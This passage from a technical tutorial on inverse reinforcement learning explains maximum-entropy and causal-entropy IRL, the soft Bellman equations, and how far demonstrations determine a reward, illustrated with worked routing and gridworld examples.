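With those features, a separate weight for each road segment, and 80% of the trips for training, the companion study's model also matched 82.6% of route distance. The features and the amount of training data both changed, so the gain over 78.79% can't be credited to either alone.

These results are evidence that the weights transfer to new goals on a known map. The training and test trips came from the same city and the same group of drivers, and the road network had deterministic transitions. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that the weights could also carry over to unfamiliar road networks, but they did not test a second city or a change in transition probabilities.

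### Rewards from neural networks

A weighted sum requires someone to choose the features, and it cannot represent a reward that depends on combinations of them unless someone adds those combinations as features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The two passes stay the same. The log-likelihood's derivative with respect to the reward of a state is

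demonstrated visits to the state − expected visits under the model.

Backpropagation then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this difference. If the real courier visits C on 50% of trips and the model expects 60%, the error signal at C is −0.1, and the network lowers its reward for C and for states that look similar. With a single linear layer, this is the same as the original method. With more layers, the log-likelihood is still concave in the rewards but no longer in the network's parameters, so training can stop at different rewards depending on where it starts.

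Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the network on a grid whose cells were randomly red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood, including itself, were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours cannot represent this, because turning a given cell blue always changes the sum by the same amount. In the demonstrations, 30% of the actions were random. The network recovered the pattern with high accuracy and clearly outperformed the linear method on both the training maps and new random maps.

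The new maps had different layouts, so this is also evidence of transfer, though under favourable conditions, because the moves worked as before and the true reward depended only on the colours the network could see. In a further test, the network received only the contents of each cell and had to learn the spatial features itself. It approached its earlier performance but needed more demonstrations. *Watch This* (2016) applied the approach to path planning in urban environments, with sensor measurements as the network's input.

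### Sampling paths when exact sums are impossible

Exact sums remain practical for small environments. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) compute Z exactly on a grid of 36 cells. The computation required grows with the number of states times actions times path length. They use Z to infer separate weights for two groups of demonstrators, one preferring grass and one preferring rocks, and to infer which cells neither group may enter. From 20 paths, the method found the forbidden water cells, but it also marked some permitted cells as forbidden because no demonstrator had visited them.

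A robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so a program can't visit every state. Its transition probabilities may also be unknown. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from sampled paths instead. If a sampler produces each path with probability q(path), then

Z ≈ average of exp(reward(path)) / q(path) over the samples.

Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler chooses each path. Suppose the sampler picks the courier's three original routes equally often. The two short routes then each give (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, and the long one gives (1/8)/(1/3) = 0.375. The average of these three values is the correct 0.625, but the average from a small sample could be far from it. If the sampler instead follows the model's probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, every sample gives exactly 0.625. The best sampler is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current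 reward, but that policy is not known in advance.

In each iteration of guided cost learning, the robot executes the current policy to collect samples, the algorithm updates the reward using the demonstrations and all samples so far, and then it improves the policy for the new reward. The policy update fits simple local models of the robot's motion to the samples, so it needs no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) relates these alternating updates to adversarial training, the basis of adversarial IRL.

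Poor samples can distort the reward. When the batches were small, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the samples, because otherwise the objective often became unbounded. If the demonstrations are left out, the algorithm can keep raising the reward of the demonstrated paths without a matching increase in its estimate of Z. They also note that a few demonstrations may not be enough to learn a reward that works everywhere in a complex task, in which case they suggest keeping the learned policy. A robot can then perform the task it saw, but it has no reward it could safely use to replan after the environment changes.

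*MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) obtains expected counts by running the current policy in a simulator and averaging the features. A person watches a robot that already has a policy and takes over when it behaves badly. The method learns only a residual reward, the difference between the person's reward and the one behind the existing policy. This should require fewer interventions, since features on which the two rewards agree need no residual weight. However, the original reward stays unknown, so the residual weights don't fully describe what the person wants, and a planner in a new environment would still depend on the old policy.

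### Route planning at world scale

Google's road network has about 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million more. They split the world into regions with separate reward models and compressed the network, partly by merging each road segment that has only one exit with the segment it leads to. Compression made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy. They also started the backward pass from the exponentiated reward of the best route from each state, which saved another 16% of training time. On the courier's original map, this means starting at 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B and C, which is closer to the final values than starting at zero.

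Barnes and colleagues' main algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, adds up all options for the first H steps and assumes the single best route after that. With unlimited H it is MaxEnt IRL, with H = 1 it is the action-level model, and with H = 0 it is a form of maximum-margin planning. The best setting, H = 10, trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL, but its accuracy was only about 0.2 percentage points higher than the next-best method's. They suggest that people may plan this way too, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest.

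The existing baseline minimised predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) report that the share of driving trips on which the suggested route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide, a relative gain of 15.9%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, they report a gain of 24.1%, based on nine metropolitan areas. They also report that the model improved routes in live experiments with users.

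Results for driving in the nine areas show where the gain came from:

| Reward and method | Exact route matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| MaxEnt IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.2% |
| MaxEnt IRL, neural network | 45.4% |
| MaxEnt IRL, one weight per road segment | 49.2% |
| MaxEnt IRL, neural network plus one weight per road segment | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon, same reward | 50.3% |

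The neural network alone barely improved on the weighted sum, while giving each road segment its own weight added four points. Those weights work for any destination but cannot transfer to other roads. Reward models trained in one region were also less accurate in others, which Barnes and colleagues cite as a reason not to train in one area and deploy worldwide.

Some individual weights correct errors in the map rather than describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The trips showed that people drove straight through, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment. If someone began locking the gate, a planner using the old weights would keep sending drivers to it.

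## Random transitions and the causal-entropy correction

When transitions are random, an agent's actions don't fully determine its path. For example, a robot on ice may slip. Ziebart and colleagues covered such cases in 2008 with an approximation that, in effect, treats the agent as having some control over random outcomes.

### The price of a lucky outcome

Their starting point was exact. Suppose chance settles in advance where every action in every state would lead, and call one complete list of such outcomes o. For a given o the environment is deterministic, so the exponential path formula applies, with its own partition function Z(θ, o). Averaging over all lists gives the path probabilities, but there are far too many lists to sum over. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every o. This gives

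P(path) ≈ exp(θ · f(path)) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × … / Z(θ).

The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still teaches this form for random environments in 2026.

Even the exact version treats the agent as if it knew o before setting out, because for each o it spreads probability over the paths that o allows. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, object that a real agent learns an outcome only after acting. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, describe the result as an "overly optimistic agent". In their example, a robot crosses a grid where wind sometimes pushes it off course. The model underweights the chance of slipping, so it fails to predict that the robot will correct its course after a slip.

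The approximation has the same bias. Since T = exp(ln T), multiplying by a transition probability T is the same as adding ln T to the path's reward. An outcome that depends on a fair coin lowers the reward by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred outcome lowers it by 4.6. The approximation therefore gives more weight to a path with a 1% chance of a reward of 10 than to one with a certain reward of 5. Gleave and Toyer call this reduction a "log cost", and point out that no real policy can make an unlikely transition more likely by giving up reward. If a path includes a transition with probability ε, the path's probability cannot exceed ε, however large the reward.

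### A risky shortcut

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the bias with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A sure route leads from the start through a middle state to the goal in two steps. A shortcut takes one step and leads to the goal or a trap with equal probability. The agent receives +1 on arriving at the goal, −100 at the trap, and 0 at the middle state. Discounting begins with the second step, so the sure route is worth γ, and the shortcut is worth (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5 on average.

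In the path formula, the lucky path scores 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 and the sure path scores γ. The gamble is therefore the more likely choice whenever γ < 0.31. With γ = 0.2, the numbers are:

| Path | Reward | Log of transition probability | Exponentiated score | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure route | 0.2 | 0 | 1.22 | 47% |
| Shortcut, goal | 1 | −0.69 | 1.36 | 53% |
| Shortcut, trap | −100 | −0.69 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

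No policy can produce these probabilities. Even an agent that gambled every time would reach the goal by the shortcut in only 50% of runs and fall into the trap in the rest. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) justifies changing the method on the grounds that the best distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the environment's transitions.

The threshold of 0.31 depends on when discounting begins. If it began with the first step, the lucky path would score γ − 0.69 and the sure path γ². The gamble would never be the more likely choice, because γ − γ² is at most 0.25, which is less than 0.69. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, uses a version that lasts five steps and gives the goal reward on every step spent at the goal. Arriving one step earlier then adds 1 to the total reward, which is more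 than ln 2 (about 0.69), so the lucky path outranks the direct sure path even without discounting.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were ten times as large, the original threshold would rise to 0.93, because the penalty for relying on luck would still be only 0.69. A more consistent demonstrator has larger weights, so the path formula makes consistent agents look luckier. The bias also persists above the threshold. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, the model still gives the shortcut a probability of 36%.

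### How the bias reaches the weights

Suppose a driver chooses between a valley road, which always adds one hour of delay, and a mountain pass, which is equally likely to be clear, adding no delay, or snowed in, adding three hours. The driver's true reward weight is −1 per hour of delay. The driver averages over outcomes before choosing, so the valley is worth −1 and the pass −1.5. The driver chooses each road with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so takes the pass on 38% of trips, with an average delay of 1.19 hours.

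At the true weight of −1, the path formula gives an average delay of 0.50 hours, although no choice between these roads averages less than one hour. To match the observed average of 1.19 hours, the fit has to shrink the delay weight until the formula barely favors lucky outcomes. This gives θ ≈ −0.05, about 1/19 of the true weight, and a predicted probability of 49% for the pass.

Ratios between weights are no longer reliable either. If the same driver also separately chooses between a toll road and an equally fast free road, that choice involves no randomness, so the method recovers the toll weight correctly. The estimated value of an hour in toll money is then too low by a factor of 19.

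The two-pass algorithm from the 2008 paper, with its inexact counts, does worse here. It gives the pass a probability of at least 48.6% at every weight, so it cannot match a driver who takes the pass on 38% of trips. The model's average delay is always too high, so each update makes θ more negative. By θ = −3, the probability of taking the pass has risen to 91%, because a larger penalty on delay gives more weight to the chance that the pass is clear.

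### Causal entropy

The entropy of a path includes uncertainty about what the agent will do and about how the environment will respond. For a policy acting under transition probabilities T from a fixed start, without discounting,

H(path) = Σ H(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The first sum is the causal entropy. With discounting, it is

H(A‖S) = E[−Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The second sum is the entropy of the transitions, which the agent can raise by choosing actions with uncertain results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy". Suppose the driver has no preference about delay. Causal entropy is highest when the driver takes each road half the time. Path entropy is highest when all three possible paths are equally likely, which means taking the pass on two trips out of three:

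| Probability of taking the pass | Causal entropy (nats) | Transition entropy (nats) | Path entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

Multiplying by the transition probabilities T, as the 2008 formula does, removes this bonus, but the fitted distribution can still give outcomes different probabilities from the true ones. Without discounting, the fitted distribution maximises causal entropy minus a penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities. If it treats a fair-coin gamble as always succeeding, the penalty is ln 2. Causal-entropy IRL instead holds the transition probabilities fixed and varies only the policy.

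In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues called their earlier treatment approximate and proposed maximising entropy relative to the environment's dynamics. This relative entropy equals the causal entropy when the only distributions allowed are those a policy can produce. Their recursion is the same as the one in causal-entropy IRL, except that the printed formula is missing a logarithm.

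The 2010 paper generalised the idea using causal entropy, a concept from the theory of communication channels with feedback. "Causal" means that each action may depend on the states up to that moment but not on later ones. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved a guarantee for an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's expected feature counts and must predict each action from what has happened so far. Of all ways of predicting, the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss, measured by the negative log-probability of the actions. They note that maximising path entropy and then averaging over future states lacks this guarantee.

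### The soft Bellman equations

The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy whose expected feature counts equal those of the demonstrator. As before, a multiplier θ prices each feature constraint. For a given θ, the policy must maximise

E[Σ γᵗ (θ · f(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ))],

the expected reward plus the causal entropy. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the solution follows by working backwards:

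1. At the last step in state s, let Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a). The policy must maximise Σ π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − ln π(a|s)), with probabilities that add up to one.
2. Set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero, as in the derivation of the path formula. This makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).
3. With the soft value V(s) defined as in the deterministic case, ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting this into the expression in step 1 shows that its highest value is V(s).
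4. One step earlier, action a earns θ · f(s, a) at once and leads to a state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a), from which the best achievable value is V(s′). The problem has the same form as in step 1, with a new Q.

The result is the soft Bellman equations and the soft-optimal policy:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

When a task has a fixed number of steps, all three depend on how many steps remain. When it has no fixed end, repeating the calculation converges to a single solution if γ < 1. Replacing the soft maximum in V with an ordinary maximum gives the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

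Under deterministic transitions, the average in Q has only one term, and the equations reduce to those of MaxEnt IRL. The correction therefore leaves the results for taxi routes and Google Maps unchanged. With random transitions and no discounting, the path formula uses

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + ln Σ T(s′|s, a) exp(V(s′)).

The logarithm of the average of exponentiated values is never smaller than the average of the values themselves, so this Q overvalues any action whose outcomes differ in value. For small differences, the excess is about half the variance. If chance moves the value up or down by 0.1, the excess is 0.005, and the 2008 assumption that randomness hardly matters is reasonable. The path formula gives −0.64 for the mountain pass instead of −1.5. The soft Bellman equations give −49.5 for the gamble in the risky shortcut and γ for the sure route, so at γ = 0.2 the soft-optimal policy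 gambles about three times in 10²² runs.

The distinction still matters for methods built on the path formula. Gleave and Toyer regard guided cost learning, the sampling method for robots, as well founded only under deterministic dynamics. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus the entropy of each action choice, which leads to the soft Bellman equations. But its likelihood for that demonstrator is the path formula with transition probabilities, which is correct only when the transitions are deterministic.

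Economists had derived almost the same model from different assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the soft-optimal policy also describes an agent who always picks the best action, but whose reward for each action includes a random part that the observer cannot see. The equations agree if these hidden parts are independent over time and follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped.

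### Fitting the weights

The gradient is again a difference of feature counts. Each demonstrated choice has log-probability Q(s, a) − V(s). When these are added up along a path, with discounting, each choice contributes its reward, plus γ times the expected V of the next state, minus V of the current state. If the outcomes in the demonstrations follow T, the V terms cancel on average except for the first. The average log-probability is then

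L(θ) = θ · f̃ − V(s₀),

where f̃ is the demonstrator's average discounted feature counts and V(s₀) has taken the place of ln Z. Differentiating V gives

∇V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) ∇V(s′)].

Following this recursion forward adds up the features the policy expects to collect from s, so

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)],

with the expectation taken under the soft-optimal policy. L is also still concave. (Gleave and Toyer call the original entropy problem non-convex. That is true in terms of the probability of each action at each step, while the 2010 paper shows that it is convex in terms of causally conditioned probabilities, which are products of those.)

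The algorithm still has two passes, and the only change is that the backward pass now averages V over outcomes. The forward pass then gives exact counts, because the model no longer alters the outcome probabilities. In the mountain-pass example, matching the average delay of 1.19 hours gives θ = −1, the driver's true weight.

With few demonstrations, chance outcomes cause a different error. Suppose the driver takes the pass on four of ten trips and finds it clear on three of those four. The average delay is 0.9 hours, which no policy can achieve, so θ decreases without limit. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey avoid this by using expected counts under the known transition probabilities for the demonstrator as well. Each trip over the pass then counts as 1.5 hours whatever the weather was, the average is 1.2 hours, and θ is −0.81.

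### Tests with random outcomes

Freire and colleagues ran both methods on their version of the risky shortcut, with 15 random seeds and demonstrations from an optimal agent. The policies learned by MaxEnt IRL earned low returns, while those from causal-entropy IRL did well. Both implementations came from the same software library, so coding differences are unlikely to explain the gap. But the task was designed to expose this flaw, so the result is weak evidence of how often it matters elsewhere.

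Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested predictions in a less tailored setting. Three simulated agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about sharing a cell with the others. An attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. In each of six settings, the models trained on five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal model consistently assigned the actual actions higher probability than a model that averages over future states, as the 2008 method does. The agents chose optimal actions for a randomly drawn planning horizon, so neither model described them exactly. The experiment did not compare the recovered weights with the true ones.

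A helicopter simulation in the same paper does test planning with recovered weights. Causal-entropy IRL learned a cost function from five noisy demonstrations of hovering, and the optimal controller for that function outperformed the demonstrations under the true cost. Maximum-margin planning did poorly on the same data. However, the experiment didn't include a path-entropy model, and the controller flew in the same simulated conditions as the demonstrator.

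### What the correction leaves open

The correction removes the optimistic bias from learning and prediction when the transition probabilities are known, but incorrect probabilities can still distort the weights. It also assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator, who is indifferent between a certain reward and a gamble with the same average, because the soft Bellman equations average over outcomes. Modeling a driver who particularly dreads long delays would require an additional feature, such as whether the delay exceeds two hours.

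In some cases, the correction removes a wrong estimate of the weight without providing another. If snow on the pass added two hours instead of three, both roads would average one hour of delay. Every policy would then have the same expected delay, and a soft-optimal driver would choose evenly between the roads whatever the weight of delay. Causal-entropy IRL correctly leaves the weight undetermined, while the path formula returns zero, even if the driver hates delay.

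More generally, the observed choices in a state determine only the differences between the Q values of its actions. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) reproduces any soft-optimal policy, because every V is then zero. For the driver in the original example, this reward is −0.47 for the valley road and −0.97 for the pass. These values give the same 38% probability of taking the pass as a weight of −1 per hour, but they contain no information about delay.

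## What the demonstrations leave undetermined

Recording more of the mountain-pass driver's trips would not show which of the two rewards is true, because both already fit the driver's choices perfectly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given soft-optimal policy. They assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature exactly, so sampling error does not affect the result.

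### One free number per state

Let π be a policy that gives every action a positive probability, and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues' first theorem is that exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

R(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where τ is the temperature and the average is over next states under T(s′|s, a). With a temperature, the soft value becomes V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) and the policy becomes π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). The proof has three steps:

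1. **At most one reward fits.** Taking logarithms in the policy equation gives τ ln π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s). If V is to equal v, solving for R gives the formula.
2. **With this reward, v satisfies the soft Bellman equations.** Setting V = v gives Q(s, a) = v(s) + τ ln π(a|s). Then τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) = v(s) + τ ln Σ π(a|s), which is v(s), because the probabilities add up to one.
3. **No other function satisfies them when γ < 1.** Suppose V does, and take the state where the gap V − v is smallest. The equations imply that this gap is at least γ times an average of the gaps at the next states, and so at least γ times itself. A negative number cannot meet that condition. The mirror-image argument at the largest gap shows that it cannot be positive, so V = v.

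The policy depends on Q, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows, and v determines how the sum splits between the two. A driver who turns left because the shop lies that way behaves exactly like one who enjoys turning left at that junction. Choosing v = 0 makes all of Q immediate reward, which gives Rawat and Rust's reward, under which the agent gains nothing by planning ahead.

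With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since its probabilities add up to one. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state. One degree of freedom is harmless, because raising v by c in every state adds the same constant, (1 − γ)c, to every reward.

The same rearrangement works for a task that always ends, such as the commute. Under θ = (−1, −4), each motorway leg earns −7 and each street leg −8. Raising v(Bridge) by 7 lowers the rewards of both legs out of Home by 7, to −14 and −15, and raises the rewards of both legs out of the Bridge by 7, to 0 and −1. The four routes still total −14, −15, −15 and −16. Nobody watching this commuter could tell whether driving is equally unpleasant on both sides of the river or whether nearly all the unpleasantness comes before the bridge.

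Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem on a random environment with ten states and five actions. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and ran it from six random starting points. The learned policy differed from the true one by amounts on the order of 0.0001, but the learned reward was not the true reward.

### Potential shaping

If two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy, subtracting one from the other cancels the term τ ln π(a|s) and leaves u(s) − γ E[u(s′)], where u is the difference between their value functions. Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* as a way to change a reward without changing which policy is best.

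Potential shaping is harmless because the added terms cancel along a path:

[u(s₀) − γu(s₁)] + γ[u(s₁) − γu(s₂)] + γ²[u(s₂) − γu(s₃)] + … = u(s₀).

Every path from s₀ gains the same total. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward can make the wrong policy optimal, except adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant.

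Gleave and Toyer extend the first result to soft-optimal policies. Shaping moves the Q values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the action probabilities depend only on differences between Q values. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves optimal policies unchanged, but it changes soft-optimal ones because it affects how consistently the agent chooses the actions with the highest Q values.

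Ng, Harada and Russell's extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal under any transition probabilities. The formula for R(s, a) instead contains an average of v(s′) under the training transition probabilities. In the commute, the first subtracts 7 when the driver arrives at the Bridge, while the second subtracts 7 when the driver takes either leg out of Home. These penalties are the same on the original map, but they differ if a leg out of Home ever leads somewhere else.

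### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state reduces the freedom. Shaping can then turn one such reward into another only if u(s) − γ E[u(s′)] is the same for every action in s. When transitions are deterministic, u must therefore be equal at all the states the agent can reach from s in one step.

Call two states linked if some state leads to both of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, u must be constant, and the policy determines the reward up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer give this proof and an example where the condition fails. Suppose a robot on a chequered floor must move to an adjacent tile at every step. Each tile leads only to tiles of the other colour, so no white tile is linked to a black one. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white tile and subtracting 10 from that of every black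 tile doesn't change the robot's choices, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The robot has to alternate colours, so we can't infer from its behaviour which colour it prefers. If it could also stay where it is, all tiles would be linked and the ambiguity would disappear.

Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, meet the condition. Cao and colleagues show that linked states are not enough when transitions are random. If the agent has only one action, which can lead to any state, all states are linked, but there are no choices to learn from. They prove that linking is enough if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as possible next states.

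The assumption itself can also be wrong, and sometimes the policy shows this. Both legs out of Home lead to the Bridge, so a reward that depends only on the state would make them equally attractive. A commuter who takes the motorway on 80% of mornings therefore contradicts it. In general, a state-only reward exists only if some v satisfies

τ [ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s)] = γ (E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b])

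for all states and all pairs of actions. If none does, Cao and colleagues suggest using the v that comes closest in the least-squares sense, which yields a reward that depends relatively little on the action.

### Deadlines

Demonstrations reveal more about an agent's reward when the agent has a deadline, if the reward stays the same over time. Suppose a street musician plays in square A or square B, and after each hour either stays or walks to the other square, until it is time to go home. In the last hour, the musician stays or walks equally often in both squares, so walking itself neither adds to the reward nor subtracts from it. With two hours left, the musician in A walks to B 73% of the time. The odds are about e to 1, so with τ = 1 and no discounting, an hour in B is worth 1 more than an hour in A.

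The general argument has the same two parts. At the last time step only the immediate reward matters, so the policy there determines the reward up to one unknown number per state, v(s). One time step earlier, the agent also considers v at the next state, so the change in its policy between the two time steps shows how v differs between the states it can reach. If the musician never stopped playing, the policy would be the same at every hour and there would be no change to observe.

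Kim and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this case for deterministic transitions and no reward for the final state. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and a known final reward. They use two conditions. First, the agent must be able to reach every state from the start in the same number of steps. Second, if we list the expected number of visits to each state for every sequence of actions, there must be as many linearly independent lists as there are states. If only the first condition holds, the reward remains ambiguous.

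When transitions are deterministic, simpler tests are available:

- If the agent can stay put in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. The musician meets this test with d = 1, so two hours suffice.
- If two loops lead back to the start and their lengths m and n have no common factor, d + mn steps are enough. In Cao and colleagues' example, A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, and a deadline of 7 steps suffices.

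The chequered floor doesn't meet the conditions, because every loop on it has an even length. The commute doesn't meet them either, because the driver is always at Home with two legs left and at the Bridge with one, so an observer can't compare choices made in the same place with different numbers of legs left. Even where the conditions hold, the observer has to estimate a separate policy for each number of remaining steps, which takes many complete runs.

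### Features that always occur together

Feature weights restrict the reward differently, so a shaping term can cause ambiguity only if some combination of features reproduces it. In the commute, the legs on both sides of the river have the same mileage, so no pair of mileage weights can subtract 7 from the reward on one side and add it back on the other. If the features also counted legs before the river and legs after it, every route would have one of each, and the ambiguity would return.

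The likelihood shows which combinations of features cause trouble. With deterministic transitions and τ = 1, the gradient of the average log-probability L(θ) is f̃ − E[f(path)]. Changing θⱼ slightly changes the probability of a path at the rate P(path) × (fⱼ(path) − E[fⱼ]). Differentiating the gradient therefore gives

−∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = E[fᵢfⱼ] − E[fᵢ]E[fⱼ],

which is the covariance of feature counts i and j under the model. If the weights move in a direction d, the curvature of L is the variance of d · f(path). When this variance is zero, d · f(path) has the same value c on every path. Adding t times d to the weights then multiplies every path's exponentiated reward by e^(tc). It multiplies Z by the same factor, so no probability changes.

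Suppose that every toll road in the training city is a bridge and every bridge charges a toll. A driver can cross a toll bridge or take a route that is otherwise equally good, and crosses the bridge on 12% of trips. The odds are e⁻² to 1, so θ_toll + θ_bridge = −2. The individual weights could be anything with that sum:

| θ_toll | θ_bridge | Share of trips over the toll bridge | Reward for a toll road without a bridge |
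|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 12% | −1 |
| −2 | 0 | 12% | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 12% | 3 |

Each trip in the training city, including those held back for testing, has the same probability under all four rows, so a good test score there is no evidence that the toll weight is right. An error in that weight would appear only where a toll road has no bridge.

Gradient ascent still returns a single pair of weights, but which pair depends on where it starts. The toll and bridge counts are equal on every trip, so the two components of the gradient are always equal and both weights change by the same amount. If both start at zero, they stop at −1 each. If θ_toll starts at 1 and θ_bridge at 0, they stop at −0.5 and −1.5, still 1 apart.

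The learned weights also depend on the units. Suppose each bridge charges two euros and the modeller records tolls in euros instead of counting toll roads. Starting from zero, the algorithm moves the toll weight twice as fast as the bridge weight and stops at −0.8 per euro and −0.4 per bridge. A two-euro toll road without a bridge would then have a reward of −1.6 instead of −1, although the driver and the trips are the same.

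Penalties on the weights do not solve the problem. In the original units, a squared penalty favours an equal split, but that split comes from the penalty and is not evidence about the driver. An absolute-value penalty with equal tolerances does not distinguish between (−1, −1), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), since the magnitudes add up to 2 in each case.

With random transitions, a feature can vary a lot even when its weight can't be learned. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the curvature then includes only variation from the agent's choices, not from luck. For example, snow on the mountain pass might add two hours to one trip and three to another, but no choice affects the expected delay, so the curvature is zero.

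They also prove that the directions of zero curvature are the same at every θ, because a soft-optimal agent takes every available action with nonzero probability. A modeller who knows the transition probabilities can therefore find these directions before collecting demonstrations, for instance by computing the curvature at θ = 0. In the training city, this calculation would show that the weights on tolls and bridges cannot be separated.

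### What more data can and cannot fix

More demonstrations make the weights more accurate in the directions where the curvature is positive. The driver who averaged 0.5 hard left turns per trip over 20 trips had an estimated weight of −0.83 on those turns. The variance of the number of turns per trip under the fitted model is 0.48, so the standard error is about 1/√(20 × 0.48) = 0.32. With 2,000 trips it would be 0.03.

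This calculation relies on a large-sample approximation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version with explicit error bounds that hold with high probability once the number of demonstrations n is large enough. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n when the error in each direction is weighted by the curvature there. The mismatch between the learned and true path distributions has a part due to limited data, which shrinks at the same rate. Earlier bounds on how well the learned reward explains the demonstrator shrank only as 1/√n. The new bounds apply even if no weights reproduce the demonstrator exactly, in which case the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights.

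Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on this rate when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. For τ = 1 and any estimator, there are true weights for which the squared error is at least a constant times d/n with probability at least 1/2, where d is now the number of weights.

Weighting by curvature can make the rate look better than it is for an individual weight. Suppose the training city also has a free bridge, so remote that drivers use it on only one trip in 1,000, and other features account for the extra distance. The toll and bridge weights can now be learned separately. After 10,000 trips, the standard error is about 0.03 for their sum but about 0.3 for the bridge weight alone. Reducing the second error to 0.03 would take a million trips.

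Luck can also slow learning. In the original mountain-pass example, where snow adds three hours, the weather accounts for about 94% of the variance in delay. An estimate based on the observed average delay needs about 15 times as many trips to be as accurate as one that counts every trip over the pass as the expected 1.5-hour delay. Maximising the probability of the observed actions also removes this noise, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with random transitions this likelihood is no longer concave in the reward, so an algorithm can get stuck before reaching the maximum. They leave open whether any method can be both as accurate as possible and efficient to compute.

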